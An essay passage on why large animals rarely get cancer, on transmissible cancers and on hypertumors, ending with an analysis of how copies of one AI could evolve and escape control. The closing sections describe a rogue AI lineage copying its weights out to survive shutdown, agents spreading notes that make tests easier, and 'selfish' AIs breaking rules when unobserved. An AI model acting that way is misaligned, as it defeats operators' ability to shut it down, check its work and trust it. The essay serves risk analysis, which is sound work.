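Elephant and human cells had similar numbers of DNA breaks, so extra damage does not explain why more elephant cells died. The difference was larger with doxorubicin, a cancer drug that damages DNA, after which 24.8% of elephant cells died, compared with 8.1% of human cells. Cells from six Asian elephants also died about twice as often as human cells after radiation, though the response was weaker in older animals.

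Abegglen and colleagues describe cell death as rising in proportion to the number of TP53 copies, but 20 times as many copies only doubled it. They calculate that an elephant, with about 100 times as many cells as a person, could offset its size with a mutation rate 2.17 times lower. This works in a model where cancer takes six mutations, since 2.17^6 is about 104. Their suggestion that doubling cell death could lower the mutation rate by that much is harder to accept. In their experiment, about 93% of human cells and 85% of elephant cells escaped the extra cell death. For the surviving elephant cells to have half as many mutations, the few that died would have to include a large share of the most heavily mutated cells.

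Later experiments gave better evidence that the retrogenes help cause the response. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that elephant cells activate their p53 defenses after less damage than cells from the hyrax, aardvark and armadillo. According to the commentary *How elephants beat cancer*, the team also showed that elephant cells need the retrogenes for their heightened response, and that adding the retrogenes to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to damage.

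How the retrogenes work is less clear. *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* reports that 14 of the 19 could encode shortened p53 proteins. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* adds that, unlike normal p53, they don't switch on other genes. *Beyond the Lab* describes the idea that they may act as decoys for MDM2, the protein that marks p53 for breakdown, which would let normal p53 build up. At least one may kill cells more directly. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* traces its effect to the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy and can also start the cell's self-destruction.

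### A dead gene that works again

Elephants also have several extra copies of LIF, a gene for a signaling protein. Most are pseudogenes, which are genes disabled by mutations. One copy, LIF6, regained a function, so the biologist Vincent Lynch calls it a "zombie gene." *A zombie LIF gene in elephants is up-regulated by TP53* (Vazquez, Sulak and colleagues, 2018) found that p53 turns on LIF6 after DNA damage. The LIF6 protein then moves to the mitochondria and triggers apoptosis, which gives p53 an additional way to kill a damaged cell.

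Manatees and hyraxes also have extra LIF copies, but only elephants and their extinct relatives have LIF6, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Zombie Gene Protects Elephants From Cancer* (2017). The stretch of DNA that lets p53 control LIF6 evolved about 30 million years ago, around the time the elephant lineage began to grow very large. The timing is suggestive, but it is a single coincidence in one lineage. Vazquez and colleagues conclude only that LIF6 may have helped make large bodies possible and would not have been enough by itself.

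Many other genes probably contributed. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* identified 496 genes with signs of positive selection in the elephant lineage, although some of them will have nothing to do with cancer. Elephant cells may not rely on self-destruction alone. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses*, a 2025 study of a different kind of DNA damage, found that the cells also strongly halted division and kept repairing their DNA.

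### Bowhead whales: better repair

A bowhead whale can weigh more than 80,000 kilograms and live for over 200 years. If barriers increase with size and lifespan, its cells should be harder to turn cancerous than ours. Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, using fibroblasts from whales that Iñupiat hunters had caught in Alaska.

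Whale cells turned out to need fewer changes than human cells to become cancerous. To make a human fibroblast cancerous, the team had to disable p53, RB and a third restraint called PP2A, supply telomerase, and add a permanently active form of the growth gene RAS. Whale cells needed only four of these changes, since PP2A could be left working, and they then grew into tumors in mice. Whale cells were also no quicker than human cells to destroy themselves after damage, and their p53 was less active. Paniagua and Joyce (2026) note in *Insights into a long life without cancer* that whale genomes lack the TP53 duplications found in elephants.

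The whale cells were better at repairing DNA, especially when both strands had broken. A cell that rejoins the ends inaccurately may lose letters or attach the wrong pieces. Firsanov and colleagues used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to cut the same gene in mouse, cow, human and whale cells, then read the repaired DNA. Most of the repaired genes in the first three species had lost letters, while the whale cells had the largest share of genes with no change. Whale cells also gained fewer mutations than human cells after exposure to radiation and several mutagenic chemicals.

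Whales lower their risk partly through a protein called CIRBP, which cells make more of in the cold and which whale cells contain in very large amounts. Human cells repaired broken DNA better with added whale CIRBP, and whale cells repaired it worse when they had less CIRBP. Extra CIRBP also slowed the growth of tumors from human cells with cancer genes and helped fruit flies live longer and survive radiation. The human version worked in flies as well, so the whale's advantage may come mainly from how much CIRBP its cells make.

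Better DNA repair can replace an extra barrier to cancer because it makes each of the changes a cancer needs less likely. In the invented example, when a cancer needs four changes, the whale-sized animal averages 42 cancers and the human-sized one 0.001. A mutation rate 14 times lower would divide the whale-sized animal's average by 14^4, or about 38,000, which would bring it down to the human-sized animal's level. Repair also has an advantage over apoptosis in an animal that lives for two centuries, because it saves cells that the body would otherwise have to replace.

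These experiments used fibroblasts, but most human cancers begin in the cells of linings and glands, where the number of barriers may differ. Researchers are still unsure how CIRBP protects broken DNA. The bowhead's low cancer rate, which the experiments are meant to explain, is also mostly inferred from its size and long life. Not all whales seem so well protected, since Caulin and Maley put cancer's share of deaths at 18% among belugas, which are much smaller than bowheads.

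### Naked mole-rats: an early stop to crowding

The naked mole-rat helps separate the effect of a long life on cancer risk from that of a large body. It weighs about 30 to 35 grams, not much more than a mouse, but lives for 20 to 30 years and rarely gets cancer.

Normal cells in a dish stop dividing when they touch their neighbors. In 2009 Andrei Seluanov and colleagues reported that naked mole-rat fibroblasts stop while they are still much farther apart. This early stop depends on p16, a protein that blocks the enzymes that disable RB. In mice and people, the stop depends mostly on another protein, p27, which also stops naked mole-rat cells if the early stop fails. *Cell size and cancer* (Maciak and Michalak, 2014) describes the pair as a double barrier.

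In 2013 Xiao Tian and colleagues traced the early stop in cell growth to hyaluronan, a chain of sugars that fills the space between cells. The naked mole-rat's chains are more than five times as long as those of mice and people. When the team broke down the hyaluronan or prevented cells from making it, the cells packed together more densely. Cells with added cancer genes, which had not formed tumors in mice before, could then form them.

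The evidence has since weakened. In 2020 Fazal Hadi and colleagues turned naked mole-rat cells cancerous with a standard pair of cancer genes, without removing the hyaluronan. If that result is right, the animal's resistance may depend more on its immune system or on the tissue around its cells. The blind mole-rat, another long-lived burrowing rodent, has a different defense. According to Tollis and colleagues, when its cells multiply too much, they set off a wave of cell death that kills them and their neighbors.

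### Mutation rates fall as lifespan rises

In *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) looked for a general pattern, which studies of one unusual species can't establish. They sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 mammalian species and found that crypts gained fewer mutations per year in longer-lived species. Lifespan varied about 30-fold and body mass about 40,000-fold between the species, but the number of mutations at the end of life varied only about threefold.

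For mice and people, *Adult stem cell activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance* combined mutation rates with estimates of how often stem cells in the colon divide.

| Species | Divisions per year | Mutations per division | Mutations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 181 | 4.4 | about 800 |
| Human | 50 | 1 | about 50 |

At these rates a three-year-old mouse has about 2,400 mutations per stem cell and an 80-year-old person about 4,000. The yearly rates differ because human stem cells divide 3.6 times less often than mouse stem cells and gain about 4.4 times fewer mutations per division. Naked mole-rats gain about two mutations per division, which is between the mouse and human figures.

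Better DNA repair is a likely reason for the lower figure per division. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* describes a comparison of 20 rodent species with maximum lifespans from three to over 40 years, in which longer-lived species were better at repairing double-strand breaks. The ability to repair damage from sunlight was linked to sun exposure rather than lifespan. Selection seems to have improved the kinds of repair that each species' way of life required.

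Cagan and colleagues' findings could explain much of the lifespan side of Peto's paradox. In the multistage formula, the mutation rate *u* and the lifespan *t* appear only as the product *ut*, so a long life adds little risk if *u* falls as *t* rises. But the match would have to be close, because a threefold difference in *ut* still changes the risk 729-fold (3^6) if cancer takes six mutations. The pattern also doesn't explain why size adds so little risk. Mutation rates followed lifespan much more closely than any other trait the team studied, and a large animal whose cells end life with as many mutations as a mouse's still has far more cells.

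The survey also covered only one tissue and a few animals per species. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites a parallel study of the stem cells that make blood. Mice again gained mutations faster per year than people did, but people had many more by the end of their lives. So the near-equal totals in the gut may not hold throughout the body.

### Larger cells that divide more slowly

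Another proposal is that larger cells help lower the risk. If a large animal's cells are bigger than a small animal's, it has fewer cells for its weight. Large cells also tend to divide more slowly and use less energy for their size, so their metabolism should produce fewer of the reactive oxygen compounds that damage DNA.

Maciak and Michalak tested the idea on a calculation by Caulin and Maley, who had scaled up a formula for human bowel cancer to the size of a blue whale. The risk is

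*P* = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − *u*)^*d*)^*k*)^*S*

Here *u* is the chance of a mutation in a given gene at each division, *d* is the number of times a stem cell has divided, *k* is the number of mutations needed to cause cancer, and *S* is the number of stem cells in the colon. With *u* at three in a million, one division every four days, six mutations and 120 million stem cells, a person's risk of bowel cancer by age 90 is about 2.5%. With a thousand times as many stem cells, more than half of whales would have bowel cancer by age 50 and nearly all by 80.

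Maciak and Michalak point out that this calculation assumes whale cells divide as often as human cells. If they divide half as often, the expected number of cancers falls by a factor of about 62, and the whale's cancer risk by age 90 drops to 33%. If they divide a quarter as often, the risk drops below 1%. A modest slowdown can therefore offset the risk from an enormous number of cells, but over a bowhead's 200-year lifespan, even division at a quarter of the human rate would give a risk of about 53%.

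Nobody has measured how often a whale's colon cells divide, so Maciak and Michalak inferred a slower rate from cell size. Their proxy was red blood cells, which have an area of about 110 square micrometers in mice, 170 in people and 215 in whales. In a larger set of 298 records for mammals and 393 for birds, Maciak found that bigger species tended to have bigger red cells. But after correction for shared ancestry, the trend implies that a mammal a thousand times heavier has red cells with only about 1.5 times the area. Red cell size also doesn't reliably predict the size of a mammal's other cells.

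The link between cell size and metabolism has exceptions too. Mice bred for a high resting metabolism had smaller skin cells but larger liver cells than mice bred for a low one. Maciak cites unpublished results from 12 animals in which the high-metabolism mice also developed more bowel cancer. This supports a role for metabolism more than for cell size. Maciak concedes that no experiment has yet tested the cell-size explanation, and proposes using such mice to test it, since the two lines weigh the same.

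### Why selection leaves some cancer

If defenses against cancer had no drawbacks, selection could keep adding them for as long as cancer killed any animal that might still have bred. *Peto's paradox revisited* (Roche, Sprouffske and colleagues, 2012) models defenses that reduce births, in species weighing from 10 grams to a ton. Within each species, animals inherit one of 100 combinations of two rates. One is the rate at which a growth-promoting gene gets stuck on, which takes one mutation. The other is the rate at which a tumor-suppressor gene takes the first of the two hits that disable it. Lower rates mean better protection but fewer births. An animal with both kinds of damage has cancer and dies at ten times the normal rate. The researchers let the combinations compete for 4,000 generations and recorded which became most common.

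In larger species, selection favored animals whose growth genes were harder to switch on. Protection of the tumor-suppressor gene also improved with size up to a certain body mass, then suddenly weakened. This happened because strong protection against both kinds of damage reduced births too much, and the tumor-suppressor gene was the safer one to leave less protected, since disabling it takes two hits. In still larger species, its protection improved again, but populations fell below the number that their habitat could support.

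Nunney's earlier models did not include this trade-off with births. They balanced selection for cancer defenses against new mutations that weaken them. Both approaches predict that tumor-suppressor genes are better protected in larger species, but Roche and colleagues show that the improvement need not be steady. Their threshold is less certain than the general trend because it depends on the shape of the trade-off, which they chose without measurements. They also treated every cell as equally able to start a cancer, although many body cells are short-lived.

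Fossils suggest that large animals that breed fast can get by with weaker cancer defenses. Tollis and colleagues describe a study of more than 10,000 vertebrae from over 700 dinosaurs, which found bone tumors only in duck-billed dinosaurs. One of 16 *Edmontosaurus* specimens had a cancer that had spread. These animals were as heavy as elephants, but they laid many eggs, some reached full size in as little as eight years, and few may have lived beyond 16. A defense against cancer at age 40 would have been of little use to them. A single cancerous tailbone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a trade-off between fast breeding and cancer defense.

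Elephants breed slowly and continue into old age. Females raise calves throughout lives of 50 to 80 years, and older males have higher status and more chances to mate, so a cancer at 50 can still reduce the number of offspring an elephant has. Abegglen and colleagues think this is why selection for cancer protection stayed strong for so long in the elephant lineage. They still estimate that cancer causes about 4.8% of deaths among captive elephants. A new defense would spread only if it increased the total number of surviving calves, and with cancer already that rare, even a small loss of fertility could outweigh the benefit.

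## What becomes of a cancer after it escapes?

Most cancers die with the body they grew in. Many tumors stay tiny and harmless until the person dies of something else. A very few cancers have spread from one animal to another and outlived their first host, in one case by thousands of years. In theory, cheaters among a tumor's own cells can also cause it to fail.

### Tumors that stay small

Pathologists who look closely find small cancers in many people who never had symptoms. In 1985 Rubén Harach and colleagues examined thin slices of the thyroid gland from 101 autopsies in Finland and found cancers in 36 of them. Thyroid cancer kills very few people, so nearly all of these growths must stay harmless for life.

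One reason a tumor may stay small is a lack of blood. Oxygen and sugar diffuse only a short way through tissue, so, as Caulin and Maley note, a tumor can't grow past a certain size until new vessels reach it. That limit is usually a millimeter or two. The cells may keep dividing, but they die about as fast as new ones form.

The immune system can also hold a tumor at a standstill. In 2007 Catherine Koebel and colleagues, working with Robert Schreiber, gave mice a low dose of a cancer-causing chemical and kept those that developed no growing tumors. When the team later disabled the animals' T cells and interferon-gamma, tumors soon appeared in many of the mice, growing from cancer cells that were already there.

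Dormant cancer cells can remain dangerous for many years. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A transmissible melanoma-type cancer has been discovered in fish* (2026), the geneticist Adrián Báez-Ortega explains that a donated organ may contain dormant cancer cells, which can start growing in the recipient because transplant drugs suppress the immune system. In 2003 Rona MacKie and colleagues described two people who developed melanoma from the kidneys of one donor. Surgeons had removed the donor's melanoma 16 years before the transplants.

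### Why cancers rarely reach a second body

*Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* (2025) describes two barriers to contagion. Living cancer cells have to get into another animal and avoid rejection by its immune system. The second barrier is normally very strong because the cells are as foreign to the new animal as a transplanted kidney.

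Selection inside a tumor does little to prepare its cells for either barrier. It favors cells that multiply in their current body, where the ability to survive in another body gives them no advantage. A contagious cancer therefore probably needs a lucky start, such as a tumor located where its cells can rub off on other animals, in a population of close relatives. The clam study mentions low genetic diversity as a possible reason why the first dogs and devils failed to reject their tumors.

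When a cancer passes from one person to another, it nearly always spreads no further. The geneticist Beata Ujvari told Science Media Centre Spain that about 0.04% of organ recipients get a cancer from their donor. Cancer cells have also crossed the placenta from mother to fetus and entered surgeons through cuts.

Biologists now know of at least 14 lineages that have spread through animal populations.

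| Host | Known lineages | How the cells spread | Estimated origin | Effect on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | Mating, sometimes licking or sniffing | 4,000–8,500 years ago | Seldom fatal |
| Tasmanian devils | 2 | Biting | 1986 and 2011 | Usually fatal |
| Clams, mussels and other bivalves | At least 10 | Probably through seawater | Over 200 years ago for one clam lineage | Varies |
| Brown bullhead catfish | 1 | Unknown, perhaps contact during spawning | Unknown | Diseased fish can live for years |

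The count was only eight in 2019, so some of the apparent rarity is due to how few animals anyone has checked. Still, 14 is a tiny number beside the cancers that arise in animals every day.

### A dog tumor thousands of years old

The canine venereal tumor grows on dogs' genitals and spreads when they mate. In 1876 a researcher transplanted it from one dog to another, but for a long time nobody could rule out a virus that turned each new dog's own cells cancerous. According to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* (2016), DNA evidence ruled this out because the tumors share genetic markers that their hosts lack. Every tumor descends from the cells of one founder dog and still carries that dog's genome.

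Researchers estimate the tumor's age by counting a common kind of mutation, in which the DNA letter C changes to T where the next letter is G. These mutations build up at a steady rate, so dividing their number by the yearly rate gives the age. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.21 of them per 1,000 such sites in one set of DNA regions. At a rate of 0.0003435 per 1,000 sites per year, that many would take about 6,400 years to build up.

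Halving the assumed mutation rate doubles the dog cancer's estimated age. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *11,000-year-old living dog cancer reveals its secrets* (2014) reported an age of 11,000 years. Using 546 tumors from 43 countries and a more recent estimate of the rate, *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* (Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues, 2019) estimated an age of about 6,220 years, with a plausible range from 4,148 to 8,508. The cancer probably arose in Asia, stayed there for thousands of years, and reached the Americas about 500 years ago, most likely with dogs on ships.

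By 2014 the lineage had accumulated about two million mutations, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 in most human cancers. Few of them seem to have helped it. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found several possible driver mutations from the tumor's early history but little sign that selection has favored new ones since. Selection removed harmful mutations only from the most essential genes. The tumor reproduces without sex, so it can't shed damage by combining good genes from two parents. Harmful mutations may therefore keep building up, a process called Muller's ratchet. Baez-Ortega and colleagues think the tumor may be slowly losing fitness, despite its worldwide success.

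The dog cancer has acquired DNA from its hosts. Its tumors have repeatedly taken in dogs' mitochondria, which have their own small genome, and *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* suggests that the lineage might not have lasted without them. Gori and colleagues also found that one Asian branch had acquired a piece of chromosomal DNA, about 15 million letters long, from a host some 2,000 years ago. They don't know whether it was useful to the cancer.

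The tumor is fairly mild. According to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* (2014), it typically grows for a few months, then stalls or shrinks, and it rarely kills dogs except puppies and those with weak immune systems. A host that survives can mate again, so its mildness may have helped the tumor spread. It largely disappeared from many Western countries in the twentieth century, when people stopped letting dogs roam and breed freely.

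### The facial tumors of Tasmanian devils

Tasmanian devils are marsupial carnivores that often bite one another on the face. In 1996 people in northeastern Tasmania noticed devils with large facial tumors, and in 2014 researchers discovered a second, very similar cancer in the southeast. The first descends from a female devil's cells and the second from a male's. Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, compared 119 tumor genomes from known dates, which let them measure the mutation rates directly. They estimate that the second cancer arose in 2011 and the first in 1986, so the first had been spreading for about ten years before anyone recorded it.

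Devil facial tumor disease, a transmissible cancer of Tasmanian devils, now occurs across more than 90% of Tasmania, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers* (2025). *No Evidence for Distinct Transcriptomic Subgroups of Devil Facial Tumor Disease (DFTD)* (2025) reports that the disease has caused population crashes of up to 80%.

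The two cancers avoid rejection in different ways. Cells of the first turn down the genes for MHC class I, the molecules that display protein fragments to killer T cells. Cells of the second usually still carry these molecules, but they may be so similar to the host's own that T cells don't react.

The cancer cells that spread within a body can differ from those that spread to another animal. In one family of captive Tasmanian devils, a mother with a facial tumor passed cancer cells to her unweaned son, who later infected two other devils. Stammnitz and colleagues found two subclones in the mother's facial tumor. The larger one, about 90% of the cells, matched the son's tumor, while the smaller one matched the tumors that had spread to her internal organs.

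A contagious cancer also gives its hosts time to adapt, because the same disease returns in every generation. In 2016 Brendan Epstein and colleagues compared devils' DNA before and after the first cancer reached three populations. Within four to six generations, two regions of the genome had changed in the same direction in all three. Both contain genes linked to immunity or cancer. Researchers have also seen tumors shrink without treatment in a few wild devils. These findings are good evidence that devils are evolving resistance, but that resistance may not yet have slowed the disease's spread. Austin Patton and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each sick devil once infected about 3.5 others and now infects about one. Stammnitz and two coworkers reanalyzed the data in 2024 and found no support for that decline.

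### Contagious cancers in water

Bivalves have more known contagious cancers than all other animals combined. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* (2025) reports at least ten lineages in ten species. The disease resembles leukemia, with cancer cells circulating in the animal's equivalent of blood. During outbreaks on the US East Coast in the 1980s, more than 90% of soft-shell clams in some places had it.

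Sick clams release cancer cells into the sea, and neighboring clams probably take in the cells while filtering water for food. The cells can survive in seawater for days to weeks, according to *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* (2023). The study also estimates that the American and Canadian branches of the clam cancer separated about 319 years ago (range 199 to 801). The estimate is rough because the branches seem to mutate at different rates.

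A bivalve cancer can even spread beyond its original host species. *A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer* (2019) traced nearly identical cancers in South American and European mussels to a single lineage, which had probably started in a third species. Ships may have carried infected mussels between oceans. Bivalves have simpler immune systems than mammals, so the second barrier may be lower for them. Some defenses still seem to matter, since a clam cancer described by Rogers (2026) in *Dogs, devils, clams and catfish* turns down many genes involved in immune signaling.

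In July 2026 a Vermont team reported the first transmissible cancer found in fish. Since 2012 people had been catching brown bullhead catfish with raised black patches, which were melanomas, in Lake Memphremagog on the Vermont-Quebec border. The University of Vermont reports that about 30% of the lake's bullheads appear to have them. The tumors were much more closely related to one another than to the fish they were growing on, though the team had expected to find an inherited mutation that made the fish prone to cancer. Only fish old enough to breed seem to catch the disease, so the team suspects it spreads through close contact at spawning.

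### Could a tumor get cancer?

A tumor's cells compete, but they also share the blood vessels that a large tumor needs. Some of the cells use energy to make signals that cause vessels to grow. A cell that stopped making these signals would still get blood from the vessels its neighbors had attracted, and could use the saved energy to divide. By Aktipis and colleagues' definition, it would be a cheater among cancer cells, which are themselves cheaters.

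In 2007 John Nagy and colleagues proposed that cheater cells, which use a tumor's blood supply without helping to attract vessels, could protect large animals from cancer. As the cheaters spread, fewer cells attract vessels, the blood supply becomes inadequate, and parts of the tumor die. Nagy's team called the growth of cheaters a hypertumor. They assumed that a tumor has to be bigger to kill a bigger animal, which would give a hypertumor more time to evolve. Whales might then get many tumors but seldom die of them.

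The hypothesis works much better for tumors with a high turnover of cells, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tumor of a billion cells kills a mouse and one a million times larger, which takes only 20 more doublings, kills a whale. Suppose also that cheaters divide 5% faster than other tumor cells and make up one cell in 10,000 when the whale's tumor reaches the size that would kill a mouse. If no cells die, the 20 doublings take 20 cell generations. The ratio of cheaters to other cells then grows by a factor of 1.05^20, or about 2.7, and cheaters remain under 0.03% of the tumor. But if so many cells die that each doubling takes ten generations, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.05^200, or about 17,000, and cheaters make up 63% of the tumor.

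The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. Nagy's model predicts that large animals should often carry big tumors with an unusual amount of dead tissue, but Caulin and Maley wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet verified this. Zoo records suggest that larger mammals may have more tumors but fewer cancer deaths. This pattern would fit the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations.

Cheating inside tumors seems possible. In 2015 Marco Archetti and colleagues mixed two types of mouse pancreatic cancer cells, one that made a growth factor and one that lacked the gene for it. The non-producers benefited from the growth factor the others released, but in many mixtures the two types came to coexist. Cheaters can therefore spread in a tumor without destroying it.

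Caulin and Maley suggested passing a cancer through a long series of mice until it had produced enough cells for a hypertumor to evolve and weaken it. The dog tumor has gone through something similar for thousands of years and is still spreading. But this is weaker evidence against hypertumors than it seems, because each new tumor starts from a few cells. If those cells were all cheaters, the tumor might never attract enough blood to grow, and that line would end. Passage between dogs could therefore remove cheaters, much as selection between bodies removes animals prone to cancer. An ordinary tumor has no such filter because it stays in one host.

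### Life outside the host

People have kept one human cancer alive for 75 years. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumor without her permission. She died that October, but her cells, known as HeLa, kept dividing in the laboratory, and researchers around the world still grow them. HeLa cells make telomerase, which lets them divide past the usual limit, but they need warmth, a nutrient fluid and people to look after them. They have also spread by accident within laboratories. In the 1960s the geneticist Stanley Gartler tested 18 supposedly separate human cell lines and concluded that HeLa cells had probably contaminated and replaced all of them.

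A tumor usually can't live outside its host, and the exceptions depend on new hosts or a laboratory, so a cancer that kills its host nearly always dies too. An AI copy may run on any suitable computer, whoever owns it. If a rogue lineage had copied its weights to outside machines, it could survive after wrecking the larger system or after the system's operators shut that system down. The copies would still need electricity and enough computing power, and a very large model would have fewer places to run than a small one. The lineage might even take over the larger system's role, as some writers expect of anything that could overthrow a singleton.

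## Could copies of one AI evolve the way cells do?

Copies of one AI could evolve, but they don't meet the three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and an effect on reproduction) as automatically as cells do. A dividing cell inevitably makes a few errors when copying its DNA, and its daughter cells inherit them. A computer can copy an AI's weights without error, so the copies differ mainly in what they have learned, written down or received as instructions since they started. These differences can drive evolution only if later copies inherit them and if they affect how many copies are started. An operator can block any of the three conditions, but doing so usually makes the system less useful.

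In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made the early general argument that selection will act on AIs. He argues that AIs will meet all three conditions: there will be many of them, with different goals and abilities; developers will base new ones on old ones; and some kinds will spread faster than others. He mainly had in mind rival companies and armies, each with its own AIs. Copies of one model that serve one goal are a harder case for his argument, because they start out identical.

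### How exact copying removes random variation

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that technologically advanced life forms could reduce copying errors to a negligible level. For brain emulations, it might be enough to check several times that a copy matches the original before running it. He also suggested encrypting the control systems of self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of producing a working variant.

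Operators commonly check copies with a checksum, a short number that a program calculates from a file. The operator calculates it for the original and for each copy, and deletes any copy whose checksum differs. A good 256-bit checksum spreads files evenly over 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values, so a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of having the same checksum as the original.

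Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and each bit has a 1 in 10^15 chance of changing during a copy. About 1.6% of copies will contain an error. If an operator made a billion copies a second for ten billion years, and every copy was damaged, the chance that even one of the roughly 3 × 10^26 copies would pass the check is about 3 in 10^51. DNA copying makes about one error per billion letters, even after repair. At that rate, the same file would pick up about 16,000 errors each time it was copied.

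Computers can also make errors while running a model. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how to correct these errors by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. If each machine gets a step wrong once in 1,000 times, a majority of three machines will be wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in 100 million.

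These calculations assume that errors are random and independent. A checksum doesn't protect against a fault the model already had when the operator calculated the checksum, since every copy will reproduce that fault exactly. Someone who deliberately changes the file can also replace the checksum, unless the operator keeps it where they can't change it.

If copying is exact, however, evolution stops. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) concludes that a model that reproduces only by copying its weights can multiply but can't evolve. Selection lowers mutation rates in organisms because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. It never lowers them to zero, but a language model could do that to its own rate.

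### What still varies

Bostrom and Forethought both accept that exact copying leaves other sources of variation. According to Forethought, error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it can't prevent unexpected changes that result from running them correctly. An AI that works in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its habits. If its goals are not separate from the rest of its thinking, as people's seem not to be, what it learns might occasionally change them. A checksum can't detect such a change, because the checksum of the AI's weights stays the same if the AI keeps what it learns in notes, and is supposed to change anyway if an operator retrains the weights.

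Different inputs also make instances diverge. Forethought expects this to produce relatively little variation, which operators could reduce further through supervision and frequent restarts from a tested state. That is plausible if operators care most about stability, but a company that wants its instances to learn from their work has a reason to restart them less often.

Unwanted variants can also arise from new combinations. Bostrom imagined emulations that buy and share mental modules, such as one for arithmetic and another for language. Each module might work as intended, but the combination might behave in ways nobody predicted. He thought preventing every unwanted variant might require a completely static society that bans experiments and improvements, so he considered prevention useful only as a supplement to other measures.

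Operators will also introduce variation on purpose, by giving instances different roles, tools and instructions. Hendrycks points out that specialists can outperform a group of generalists, and that a varied group of AI systems tends to make better decisions than a single system. A thousand identical instances with identical inputs would mostly make the same mistakes.

Some kinds of information tolerate changes much better than others. Hintze built a tiny language model that could only recite a 1,791-character program. That program then trained the next model to recite the same text. Any error in the recital was a mutation. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others failed, because almost any wrong character breaks a program. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which a computer ignores. A change in one comment did no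 harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, as did all 20 offspring of one of them. Notes in ordinary English are more like the comments than the code, because an agent can usually still follow a note after someone has reworded it.

### Which changes outlast an instance?

Most of what happens to an instance disappears when it ends. A change becomes heritable only if it reaches something that later instances start from.

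| What changes | What happens when the instance ends | Who can inherit the change |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | It vanishes unless someone saves it | Copies that start from the saved state |
| Notes in a file | They remain until someone deletes them | Any instance that reads the file |
| Instructions to a new copy | They remain in that copy | The copy, and its successors if it passes them on |
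| Retrained weights | They remain in the new file | Every instance that starts from the file |
| Text that developers use for training | It remains in the training data | Later models, usually only in part |

An instance that answers one question and ends is like a transit cell in the gut, which is shed along with its mutations. A notes file that successive instances read and edit is more like a stem cell, because changes to it can last. An operator looking for where a rogue lineage could begin should therefore start with the files that remain after the instances end.

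The routes also differ in cost and accuracy. New weights can be copied exactly, but retraining a large model to produce them is expensive. Teaching a fresh model is expensive and inexact. When Hintze tried it with one of the smallest ready-made language models, the child model learned the instructions for reproduction almost perfectly but only part of its parent's knowledge. One generation took days of computing and billions of words and word fragments of training text. Notes cost almost nothing, but instances may shorten or reword them at every handover.

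All these routes allow an AI to pass on what it has learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. *Instrumental succession* applies the term to language models because the words and phrases people use most often become part of a model during training. Mutations in cells arise by accident, whereas a coding agent can discover a shortcut and have a thousand successors using it within hours.

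An AI can also acquire traits from instances that are not its ancestors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that when innovations pass freely between lineages, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection explains less. Cancer cells seldom exchange traits, though the contagious dog tumor has taken in DNA from its hosts. If all the instances in a unified system read one notes file, a bad entry could reach them all when they next read it. The entry would spread like an infection, whether or not it helped any lineage multiply.

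The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to whether a system can evolve. So in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want risk assessments to cover the whole system of agents around a model.

### Who decides what gets copied?

A cell reproduces by dividing, but an AI instance may have no influence over how many copies come after it. If an operator starts 1,000 instances each morning from the same file and with the same instructions, nothing those instances do affects the next day's population. They may vary a great deal, but there is no selection. Selection can begin when the operator favors successful instances or lets instances start others.

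Hendrycks measures an AI's fitness by how widely it spreads. Being useful helps an AI spread because people adopt and imitate products that work well, but an AI that only appears useful may spread just as well if nobody can tell the difference. The way a budget is allocated inside a unified system can have the same effect. If a manager program gives more machines to the teams of agents whose software passes the most tests, notes on how to write better software will spread, but so will notes on how to make the tests easier, because the program counts only passed tests.

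If agents can start copies of themselves, a note may spread just because it leads them to start more copies, even if nobody prefers the result. Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects such AIs to do well partly because they have more options. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding AI can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught.

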